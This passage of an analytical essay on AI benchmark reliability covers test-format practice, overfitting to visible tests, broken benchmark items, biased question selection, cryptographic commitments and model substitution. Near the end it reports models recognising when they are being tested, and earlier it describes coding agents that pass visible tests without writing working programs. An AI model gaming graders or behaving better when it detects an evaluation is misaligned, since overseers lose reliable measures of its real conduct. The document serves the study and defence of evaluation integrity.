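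Practising the answer format can also raise a score. A model that knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest should score 70%. If it loses track of the format on a quarter of the questions and picks a letter at random there, it scores only 59%. Some practice with multiple choice recovers the missing 11 points without teaching the model any facts.

Trainers now do some of this during pre-training. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo mixed instruction data into their pre-training text, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pre-training text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 after extensive comparisons of benchmark results. A mixture that happens to teach the test's format will tend to score higher in such comparisons,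 even if nobody has written a practice question. If the trainer later reports a score on the same benchmark, it has also used that benchmark for feedback.

A trainer can also raise a score by training a model to satisfy the grader, which usually only approximates what the evaluator cares about. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how far coding agents exploit this gap. Each of its 30 programming tasks has both visible and held-out tests, with 1,779 visible and 2,783 held-out tests overall. The task of writing a parser for JSON, a common data format, has 45 visible tests and 178 held-out ones. An agent that passes all 45 but fails many of the 178 has written a program that fits the visible tests but isn't a working parser. *SpecBench* looks for this behaviour within a single task, but a trainer who rewards a model for passing similar tests across thousands of tasks could make it a habit.

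### The newer models' lead disappears with equal practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much practice of this kind can distort a comparison. Their 56 base models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. To compare newer and older models fairly, they fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \text{noise}.$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computation used to pre-train it, and $r$ is the score from guessing. Models score at the guessing level until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, and then improve at a rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers chose November 2023 because developers began in late 2023 to report practices such as adding instruction data. Moving the date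 by a few months made little difference.

They then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again. For MMLU, these were about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The training went through each set three times, which takes very little computation compared with pre-training. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, often rising ten points or more from guessing level, and this closed almost the whole gap.

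To check this explanation, the researchers tried to recreate the lead using only the older models. They trained copies of these models for one pass through the practice data and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When both the copies and the originals received further practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

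Most of the newer models' lead on MMLU seems to come from the multiple-choice format. The alternative is a cloze test, which doesn't show the model lettered options. The evaluator calculates how likely the model is to continue the question with each possible answer, and counts the most likely one as its choice. With cloze questions, the newer models' lead on MMLU fell to less than a point. The ARC science questions and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use the cloze format. That would explain why the newer models led on them only in multiple-choice form, by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. If those models had memorised MMLU's answers, they would probably have kept some of their lead in the cloze format.

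The correction also changes which developer seems to be ahead. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After equal practice, models from all three families scored about the same for a given amount of computation. The researchers also estimated how much the best score available for a given amount of computation had risen since November 2023. The correction reduced that estimate to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

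The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because working through 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model some mathematics as well as the style of the test. If so, the equal scores show that older models could learn the skill with little compute, but not that the newer models lacked it.

The correction also requires someone to train every model in the comparison. Anyone with enough computing power can do this with open-weight models. For a closed model, the verifier would have to rely on its trainer.

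### MaxxBench and the problem of harder tasks

Evaluators can look for narrow preparation by slightly changing familiar tasks, without retraining anything. Gavin and Justin Lo did this in October 2026 with MaxxBench, which alters 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. They changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks.

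*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models, using the same testing software for the original and altered tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks but 62.5% of the altered ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

Each model had four attempts at every original task and two at every altered one. If the attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error on each drop would be about 8 points, so luck is unlikely to explain either. The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to specific benchmarks.

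But the altered tasks may be harder. An unusual requirement is one more thing to get wrong, so even a programmer who had never seen DeepSWE might do worse with it. The replication reports no control for difficulty. The two drops are also about the same size, given a margin of error of about 11 points on the difference between them, as one would expect if the changes had made the tasks harder for everyone.

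Test tasks may also leak into training data. Epoch AI explains that all 113 DeepSWE tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never submitted to the software projects involved, which limits contamination. But the tasks are no longer private. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page gives a one-line command for running them, so a trainer could have included them in the training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already shown signs of recalling hidden tests from Terminal-Bench.

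The simplest control would be a model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out. If that model fell by 12 points, only about 1 point of DeepSeek's drop and 4 of Kimi's would need another explanation. The model's score on the original tasks would have to be similar to theirs, because a model that solves 10% of them cannot fall by 13 points. Few older models may be good enough. Human programmers could be the control instead, each randomly assigned the original or altered version of a task.

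An evaluator creating a new benchmark could include the control by writing two versions of every task, publishing one chosen by coin toss, and keeping the other secret. Neither set would be systematically harder, so if later models did clearly better on the published versions, they would have gained from those particular tasks. This design would not detect the effect of general practice at programming, which would help equally with both sets.

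The drop is useful to know about even without a control. If a user asks for lowercase filenames and the agent follows the usual convention instead, it has failed, whatever the reason.

### When some models fall further than others

Differences in how much models' scores drop are more informative than a drop they all share. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a new edition of a coding benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It gives scores for six models on both the old and new editions.

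| Model | Edition 1.1 | Edition 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

SWE-2 fell from third place to last, keeping 48% of its old score while Opus kept 83%. This may be because some trainers had prepared more closely for tasks like those in the old edition.

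But the new edition is also harder. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average, and Cognition raised its standards for accepting a solution. Two models can be equally good at small changes but differ widely on large ones, so the larger tasks may have revealed a real difference that didn't show up in the old edition. Cognition could test this by separately reporting scores for the new tasks that are no larger than the old ones. If SWE-2 fell just as far on those, preparation for the old edition would become a more likely explanation.

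### Private benchmarks saturate too

If leaked questions caused most of the rise in benchmark scores, private benchmarks should hold up better than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for such a difference among 60 language-model benchmarks and didn't find one. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart. Their measure uses the gap between the highest score $s_1$ and the fifth-highest $s_5$, divided by the standard error of that gap:

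$$S = \exp(-R^2), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

The saturation measure $S$ is close to 1 when the top five models have nearly equal scores and close to 0 when their scores are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an $S$ of 0.7 or more.

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should not rely on secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful. That is sensible advice, but the comparison of private and public benchmarks behind it is weak because only four of the 60 were private. Even if secrecy halved the chance of saturation, from 48% to 24%, two or more of those four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the two groups would look alike. The study also measures how saturated each benchmark is now, not how quickly it got there, so it doesn't show that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones.

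The number of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how one calculates the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results. If the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 86%, their method treats it as a 20-question test and gives a saturation of 0.86, which is high. Using all 400 questions gives 0.05, which is low. When they tested this choice, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation categories.

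The measure also doesn't require models to reach a fixed score. Five models that all score about 30% on a very hard test would count as saturating it, although Akhtar and colleagues say this should not be taken to mean the models have mastered the task.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues think that years of optimising against the same target push the top models' scores together, even if no questions leak, but they acknowledge that their data don't identify the cause. Models that had simply become more capable would also score close together at the top of old tests, public or private, and the researchers accept that saturation can reflect real mastery.

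### Telling progress from practice and leakage

There is good evidence that some of the progress is real. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, so a single dimension, which it calls general capability, dominates the scores. Practice for one test would mostly raise the score on that test. But a trainer who prepares for one well-known benchmark probably prepares for the others too, and that would also make scores rise together. The pattern would be stronger evidence of real progress if it held on tests the trainers did not know about.

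In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude, from independent tests by the evaluation organisation METR, that public models' ability to help with AI research is improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. A model can both become more capable and practise for the test, so it matters how much of a particular lead each cause explains.

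| Check | Lead from leaked questions | Lead from practice for the test | Lead from wider capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of exactly the same kind | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Equal practice for every model | Mostly remains | Shrinks | Mostly remains |
| A different kind of test of the same capability | Disappears | Shrinks | Remains |

*What should happen to one model's lead over another under each explanation.*

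New questions of exactly the same kind can't reveal practice, because a trainer who has never seen the test questions can't have favoured them over others from the same source. If a score drops on new questions by more than luck would explain, either the old questions influenced the model in some way or the new ones are different. MaxxBench's altered tasks are different by design, so practice or greater difficulty could explain the lower scores there.

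The newer models' lead on MMLU fits the practice column well, because it shrank when the models had equal practice and almost vanished in the cloze format. The MaxxBench results can't distinguish between the explanations, since leakage, practice and harder tasks would all produce the same drop. Saturation figures can't either, because they show only that the best models have similar scores.

### When practice is a real gain

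Practising for a test is arguably acceptable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers did not ban such training, which later became normal. The researchers think prohibiting training on the test task would be equally futile, so they propose giving every model the same preparation.

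The objection is right about many tests. If practising on bug reports makes a model better at fixing bugs it has never seen, it is more useful to anyone who wants bugs fixed. A hospital that needs doctors' notes transcribed should prefer a system that has practised on such notes. Trainers are wrong only when they claim too much, for example by presenting a higher score on school mathematics problems as proof of better reasoning in general.

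How much of the gain is real depends on what the model practised. Hardly anyone needs a model to choose between four lettered options, so a gain that comes only from handling that format does little for users. Practising for the grader can even make a model less useful. For example, a coding agent that has learned to satisfy visible tests may score higher while writing programs that fail more often in use.

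Even a real gain can make comparisons between models misleading. Suppose a company plans to train whichever model it buys on its own documents. A model that is ahead only because it has had more practice may lose that lead once both models get the same training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make this point about base models, which people rarely use without adapting them.

A trainer who claims a wider capability should therefore show that the gain carries over to tasks the model wasn't prepared for. One way is to test the same knowledge in another format, as the cloze version of MMLU does. If a model scores 80% in one format and 75% in the other, and the formats use different questions, each format needs about 530 questions before the gap exceeds the 95% margin of error. Using the same questions in both would usually take fewer, because the model will get many of the same ones right both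 times.

Commitments can help here too, if they cover the format as well as the questions. An evaluator could write every question in several formats, such as multiple choice, a short written answer and a practical task, and commit to all of them. After the trainer publishes a hash of the model's weights, a public lottery would choose the format for each question. The trainer could still train the model on every format, but a model that can answer a question in any of them is closer to having the capability being tested. The formats would have to differ in more than layout, and the evaluator would need to check that none of them made the questions much harder.

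The most demanding check is a kind of test that nobody had announced when the trainer finished the model. It works properly only once, because other trainers can practise for it after the evaluator publishes the results. A buyer can run a small version of this check by trying the model on their own work. The hospital could take a few hundred of its own recordings, which no trainer has heard, and count the mistakes each system makes in transcribing them.

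## Whether a secret test set is a good one

The fourth condition requires the questions to be sound as well as representative, but a commitment locks in a test whether it is good or bad. Secrecy then stops outsiders from finding any faults in it. A hospital that tests transcription systems on its own recordings can listen again whenever a result looks odd, but a verifier who reads a score on a secret test can't check the questions behind it.

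### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In this benchmark, a model adds a feature to an existing program, and hidden tests check the result. Leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company then audited those tasks.

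1. An automatic filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run the tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

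Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the real share could be higher. The faults were of four main kinds.

| Fault | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details that the instructions don't specify | Too low |
| The instructions omit a requirement that the tests enforce | Too low |
| The instructions point to the wrong behaviour | Too low |
| The tests check too little of the feature | Too high |

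The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the passes were on tasks with some other main fault, such as a missing requirement. The model may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have seen the project's real solution in training, as models had with SWE-bench Verified.

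OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It could carry out this audit only because the tasks were public. SWE-Bench Pro also has tasks from private code, which its makers collected in a similar way. Those tasks probably have similar faults, which outsiders can't count.

Even when a test is public, people can take years to find its mistakes. MMLU dates from 2020, but in December 2026 two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder reported 63 wrong answers in its key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They tested 12 models on 5,406 of the questions and examined 69 disputed ones. The models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. This method would miss a wrong answer that the models had memorised from the key, because they would then agree with the key.

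### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

Few people could check FrontierMath's problems apart from Epoch AI, the mathematicians who wrote them, and OpenAI, which had paid for most of them. The benchmark had been in use for about a year and a half before Epoch announced how many of the problems were wrong.

Signs of errors in FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in January 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the grader had mishandled one problem. Epoch regraded its saved answers and found that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had solved it. Another problem was misstated, so Epoch corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected version. Each problem is worth about 2 percentage points on the 48-problem test. One of the public problems was also misstated, and several models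 had correctly answered the question as written.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised new scores once people had checked the flags, and the corrected version came out a month later. Epoch had corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed similar.

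A simple model explains why the rankings could survive. Suppose that no model gets credit for a broken problem. If a fraction $b$ of the test is broken and a model solves a fraction $a$ of the sound problems, its score is

$$(1-b)\,a.$$

With 42% of the test broken, a model that solves 80% of sound problems scores 46%, and one that solves 70% scores 41%. The test still ranks the models correctly, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 6, and both models look far weaker than they are. On a test of a dangerous skill, this kind of fault would make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI says benchmark results inform its decisions about safety and deployment.

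Epoch handled the errors well. It disclosed them before it had a solution, and it kept the old version's results available. But outsiders can't confirm that the corrections are right, or that Epoch checked every question equally carefully. Corrections can also introduce bias. An evaluator who rechecks only the questions that a favoured model got wrong will find the errors that lowered that model's score, but miss many that lowered its rivals' scores. The evaluator should therefore check every question, or a random sample, and rescore every model. The corrected test also needs a new commitment and a dated list of changes.

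### Choosing questions to flatter or harm a model

An evaluator can mislead people using only sound questions. Suppose they have 2,000 such questions, and a model answers 1,400 of them (70%) correctly. For a 500-question test, the evaluator can pick 400 that the model got right and 100 that it got wrong, giving it a score of 80%, or pick 300 and 200, giving it 60%. They can then commit to the test and run it officially, and every check on the commitment will succeed.

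A company that writes a benchmark to launch its own model has access to both the model and the questions, and has a reason to choose questions the model answers well. Committing to the test before the model is finished would not entirely prevent this, because the company could choose the questions by testing them on the model's predecessor, which probably makes many of the same mistakes.

Honest evaluators can also bias a test set against a particular model by accident. Suppose models A and B each solve 70% of the candidate questions, and an evaluator who wants a hard test discards every question that A solves. Model A then scores close to zero on the remaining questions, while B still scores 70% if its mistakes are independent of A's. In practice the two models would share many mistakes, so the gap would be smaller.

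A benchmark's author can also abuse trainers' wish to score well, as Wu, Hong and colleagues warn in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026).

### A biased sample that looks representative

One defence is to compare the chosen questions with the larger set they are supposed to represent, but *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) showed how a cheat can pass this kind of check. Its example is a lender that treats two groups unequally and publishes a sample of its decisions as evidence that it treats them equally.

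In their simulation, incomes in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The lender approves people in group A with incomes above 0.5 and people in group B with incomes above 0.3, so it approves 50% of group A and 70% of group B. It has 1,000 decisions on file and publishes 200, chosen so that both groups have the same approval rate, such as 60%.

A careless lender would pick the approvals and refusals it needs at random. The sample would then have too few low incomes in group A and too many in group B, and a statistician who knew the usual incomes might notice. A careful lender would make its changes near the cut-off. In group A, it would replace someone it refused at 0.49 with someone it approved at 0.51, which raises the approval rate but hardly changes the incomes.

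The researchers wrote an algorithm that finds the best choice. It minimises the Wasserstein distance between the biased distribution $\mu$ and the honest one $\nu$,

$$W(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} d(x_i, x_j)\,\pi_{ij},$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount of probability that moves between records $i$ and $j$, and $d$ measures how different those records are. The distance is small when the lender replaces people only with others who are very like them.

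Fukuchi and colleagues then gave a detector 200 independent records, without the lender's decisions, and a standard statistical test that wrongly flags 5% of honest samples. At an approval rate of 60%, the test also flagged about 5% of the stealthy samples. They proved a limit on how well this test can work for a detector who knows the true distribution exactly, and the limit falls as the Wasserstein distance shrinks. Their theorem doesn't cover other tests, which might do better. In an experiment with real records of criminal defendants, they hid a racial gap in risk scores in the same way.

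An evaluator could do this with exam questions. For each question that the favoured model got wrong, they would look for a replacement on the same topic, of similar length and difficulty, that the model got right. The finished test would have the right share of algebra and geometry, and nothing in the questions would look odd.

The detector in these experiments had no information on how the lender would have treated the people in the detector's own records. A verifier who can run the model can check more, by testing it on fresh questions from the same source as the test set. If the model's true accuracy is 70%, luck will rarely move its score on 200 fresh questions by more than about 6 points, so a published score of 80% would usually stand out. If the test set is secret, someone has to give the verifier access to that source.

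### Opening twenty questions at random

Broken questions are easier to find than biased selection, because an auditor can recognise them one at a time. With a Merkle tree, the evaluator can open just a few, drawn by public lottery. If 30% of the questions are broken and the auditor opens 20, the chance that all 20 are sound is

$$0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008,$$

or about 0.08%. An audit this small would almost certainly have revealed that SWE-Bench Pro or FrontierMath had a problem.

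A sample of 20 questions is too small to measure precisely how much of a test is broken. If an auditor finds 6 broken questions in the sample, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that between 12% and 54% of the test is broken. If they find none, up to 14% could still be broken. To show that less than 2% of a large test is broken, the auditor would have to check about 150 questions and find none broken.

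The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) examined 200 random tasks from the public development set of BIRD, which tests whether a system can turn a plain-English question into a database query, and judged 68 of the reference answers (34%) wrong. Of those 68 errors, 47 remained in a version revised after BIRD's team had organised a review by PhD students and engineers. Those reviewers may not have looked closely at every task. But if an auditor recognised only 21 of every 68 faults, the chance of finding none in 20 questions would rise from 0.08% to about 14%.

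People also disagree about what counts as an error. Estimates of the error rate in the same BIRD set range from 7% to 50%, so the auditor and the evaluator should agree on a definition before they open any test items. The errors matter for BIRD's leaderboard, where only 1 to 3 points separate the top systems. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a gap of about 5 points or less does not reliably show which of two systems is better.

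An auditor who opens a random sample of the questions can't tell whether they were chosen to favor a model, since each one may be sound. To check how they were chosen, the auditor has to see the larger pool and the rule for choosing from it.

### What an evaluator can prove about hidden questions

An evaluator can use a zero-knowledge proof to show some facts about a committed test without opening any of it. They could prove that it contains 500 different questions, that a quarter of them are labeled "algebra", or that every reference program passes its own tests.

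Such proofs cover only what a computer can check, and deciding whether a question labelled "algebra" is really about algebra takes judgement. Proving that the reference programs pass would have missed most of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro, because a project's own solution passes even tests that are too strict for other solutions. A proof about a test's mix of topics also wouldn't reveal that the test was stealthily chosen, because its author would have matched the mix on purpose.

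An automatic auditor could check more. SALUS, built by Zhou and colleagues, has several language models answer each question and compares their answers with the reference. It also learns which models are reliable on which kinds of query. On 298 tasks with known verdicts, it achieved an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 would mean no missed errors and no false alarms. An evaluator could run a system like this in a secure enclave and publish only the number of suspect questions. The models would also have to run inside the enclave, and a verifier would need to know how often the auditor is wrong on the kind of question in the test set.

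### Publishing some of the questions

Revealing the whole test afterwards, along with the models' responses, is the most thorough check, but it comes after buyers and regulators have acted on the scores. An evaluator who publishes only some of the retired questions can pick the best ones.

Splitting the test at random partly solves this problem. The evaluator publishes one half straight away and keeps the other secret, and the share of broken questions in the public half is a good estimate of the share in the secret half. The estimate is much less certain without a random split, as with SWE-Bench Pro, whose private tasks come from different projects than its public ones. For BIRD, Zhou and colleagues compared rankings on the public and hidden sets and concluded that the hidden set may have faults similar to the public set's.

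*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes audit results, checks for leaks, the unstated requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. An evaluator with a secret test could publish most of this immediately, but would have to withhold the unstated requirements until the test is retired, because trainers could train on them.

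### Should the test be public or private?

Truong and colleagues argue that a test's questions should be private and its design public. They cite a 2023 comparison in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 old programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and none of 10 recent ones. Their model is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Its questions are confidential, but its owner publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict college grades. They add that AI tests need stricter secrecy because a company can record every question its model receives, whereas students remember little of an exam.

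The studies of college grades are the most useful part of this comparison. If scores predict something that matters, the test measures something relevant, even if outsiders can't read the questions. An AI evaluator could similarly check whether scores on a coding test predict how often engineers accept a model's work. But this check would miss a fault that lowers every model's score by the same proportion, because the better models would still score higher.

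Truong and colleagues are less clear about grading. They include the rule for matching answers to the key in the content they want to keep private, but they also list scoring criteria among the things to publish. This matters because many of SWE-Bench Pro's faults were in its tests. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the general method and let an auditor inspect the rules for individual questions.

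People who want everything public argue that anything hidden invites bias and favours whoever has inside access, as OpenAI had with FrontierMath. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. People who want everything secret think a test that models can't memorise is worth more than one that others can repeat. Stanford's HELM, a collection of 42 test scenarios, is almost completely open. It publishes its prompts, the models' responses and its scoring programs, but withholds some medical questions to protect patients.

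The advantage of a public test is that anyone can count its faults. With a private one, the verifier depends on the evaluator to look for faults and to publish an embarrassing result, as Epoch did. The audits don't show that public tests are better made. The fault rates were about 30% for SWE-Bench Pro, 34% for BIRD's public set and 42% for FrontierMath, and researchers may have audited these tests because they already suspected something.

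For a decision about a new model, a private test with an outside audit is probably better than a public test. An auditor can check much of what secrecy hides, but no audit can remove a public question from a model's training data. Public tests are better suited to research that many people need to repeat. An outside auditor matters most when the evaluator has other business with model developers. Scale AI, for instance, runs the private SEAL leaderboards and also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that this data could resemble the tests closely enough to give Scale AI's customers an advantage. To check for that, an auditor would need to see both the training data and the test questions.

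## When the tested model is not the model in use

Even when an outside audit finds a test sound, the score applies only to the model that was tested. The fifth condition is that the model in use behaves as the tested one did. A company breaks this condition by testing one model and serving customers another. The condition can also fail when the company serves the same model it tested, because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

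### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

When Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a second-place Chatbot Arena rating of 1417. The announcement attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release, so developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one also did well on the Arena. Arena replied that Meta had not read its policy as intended and should have made clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to voters. Arena changed its policy to stress fair and reproducible evaluation, published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, and added the released version to the leaderboard. That version ranked 32nd later that month.

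The released model may not have been far less capable than the experimental version, even though it ranked 30 places lower. The experimental version wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, which voters may have liked for reasons that don't matter to a developer. But a developer who chose Maverick for its rank was relying on the score of a different version from the one they could download.

This kind of substitution is easy to catch when the weights are public. If Meta had published a hash of the weights behind the Arena entry, anyone could have hashed the released weights and seen that the two differed. Leaderboard operators could require such a hash and list a score under a released model's name only if the hash matches that of the released weights.

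### Demanding proof of a single answer

Customers of a closed model see only its answers, so they can't hash its weights. South and colleagues point out that a provider can switch models by sending requests to a different one on its servers, perhaps to save money or because a safer model is less useful. In what they call a Volkswagen scenario, a company tunes a model to be safe and unbiased, reports the results, and then serves the untuned version because it performs better.

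Their remedy extends the zero-knowledge proof of a test score to the answers that customers receive.

1. The provider publishes a proven score along with the hash of the model's weights.
2. It answers customers' questions at normal speed and keeps a record of each question and answer, which costs almost nothing.
3. A customer picks an answer, perhaps at random or because it looks suspicious, and demands a proof.
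4. The provider has to prove that weights with the published hash produce that answer to that question. If it can't, it has failed the challenge.

The provider doesn't know which answers customers will challenge, so it takes a risk with every answer from another model. Suppose that 1% of answers come from a cheaper model and that none of them would survive a challenge. The chance that 300 random challenges include at least one is

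$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

If the provider substitutes only one answer in a thousand, 300 challenges give about a 26% chance of detecting it, and about 3,000 are needed for a 95% chance.

Challenges are less likely to catch the provider when answers are short. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof shows only that the provider has a model that can give the answer, not that it used that model. Long answers from two models almost always differ somewhere, but if the question is multiple choice and both models would pick "B", the provider can serve the cheaper model's answer and then pass the challenge with the tested model. If the two models agree on 80% of such questions, only 0.2% of all answers could fail a challenge, and 300 challenges catch the provider about 45% of the time. However, a customer who gets the same answer from the cheaper model has lost little.

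Honest providers could fail too, because proofs usually cover a whole-number copy of the model rather than the original. Solberg's copy of Qwen2.5-32B differed from the original often enough that a 100-token answer would almost certainly contain a mismatch. The provider must therefore either serve the copy or use a proof that tolerates some differences, as Song's does.

Someone also has to pay for the challenges. Sable's proofs cost 6.4 cents each, so 300 cost about $19. South and colleagues suggest rewarding customers whose challenges expose a substitution. If a challenge costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a reward of $c/p$ covers the cost on average. With Sable, that reward would be $6.40 if 1% of answers were substitutes. But Sable's proofs leak information about the model's weights, and 300 challenges from each of 64 customers would be enough to reveal them, so a company with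 a closed model would need a different system.

### A signature on every reply

A secure enclave can link every answer, instead of a sample, to the tested model. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues designed, the enclave that serves customers first fetches the test's attestation from the public log. It then hashes the model that the provider loads and stops if the hash doesn't match the attestation. The customer then sends an encrypted question and receives the answer with a signed statement that links it to the question, the model and the test result.

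The customer can keep this statement as evidence. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator has to show in court, after an accident, that the model driving the car had passed its audit. The check also catches honest mistakes, such as an engineer deploying the wrong version.

Their design does allow one difference between the tested model and the served one. A provider may test the compressed version of a model and serve the full one. The signed reply then contains the compressed model's score, so a customer should check which version was tested.

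A provider that updates its model every month, even to fix small faults, has to repeat the test every month or keep serving an old version. South and colleagues mention worries that OpenAI's models had got worse over time. A hash would show whether a model had changed, but not whether the change had made it worse.

### The parts of a product that a weight hash leaves out

The same weights can score differently in different products. On BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 3 points higher as a team of agents than as a single agent, though the hash of its weights would be the same. A company could report the team's score and sell the cheaper single-agent version without breaking a commitment to the weights.

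The company should therefore commit to the whole configuration. It can list every setting in one file, add a hash of the model's weights, and publish a salted hash of the file before the test.

| Part of the product | What to put in the file | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's question | The full text | Parts that change by user or date |
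| Tools, such as a calculator or web search | Their names, versions and code | Outside services, including the web itself |
| Reasoning budget | The number of tokens allowed per answer | How many tokens the model chooses to use |
| Rules for picking each token | The settings and the source of random numbers | The random numbers themselves |

If the file is a Merkle tree, the company can reveal the reasoning budget to everyone and keep the system prompt secret. The challenges and signed replies then have to refer to the hashes of both the file and the weights. A challenge proof must also cover the entire input to the model. Otherwise, the company could add instructions the customer never sees, and the proof would still refer to the right weights.

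Many business customers write their own system prompts and connect their own tools, and no published score covers those combinations. A hospital that adds 2,000 words of instructions to a transcription system creates a new configuration that only the hospital can test.

### Recognising a test

A committed configuration still doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in testing and in use. The diesels in the Volkswagen emissions scandal had the same engine and software on the road as in the laboratory, so a hash of the software would have matched in both places, but the software detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only then.

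Language models can recognise tests too. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure comes from *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are in an evaluation, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

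To see what the 96% means for a score, let $r$ be the share of test tasks that the model takes for a test, and $s$ the share of ordinary tasks that it takes for one. Let $a_T$ be how often it behaves well when it thinks it is in a test, and $a_U$ how often it does so otherwise. If the tasks are alike in other respects, the model behaves well in $r a_T + (1-r) a_U$ of test tasks and $s a_T + (1-s) a_U$ of ordinary ones. The test therefore overstates good behaviour in use by

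$$(r - s)(a_T - a_U).$$

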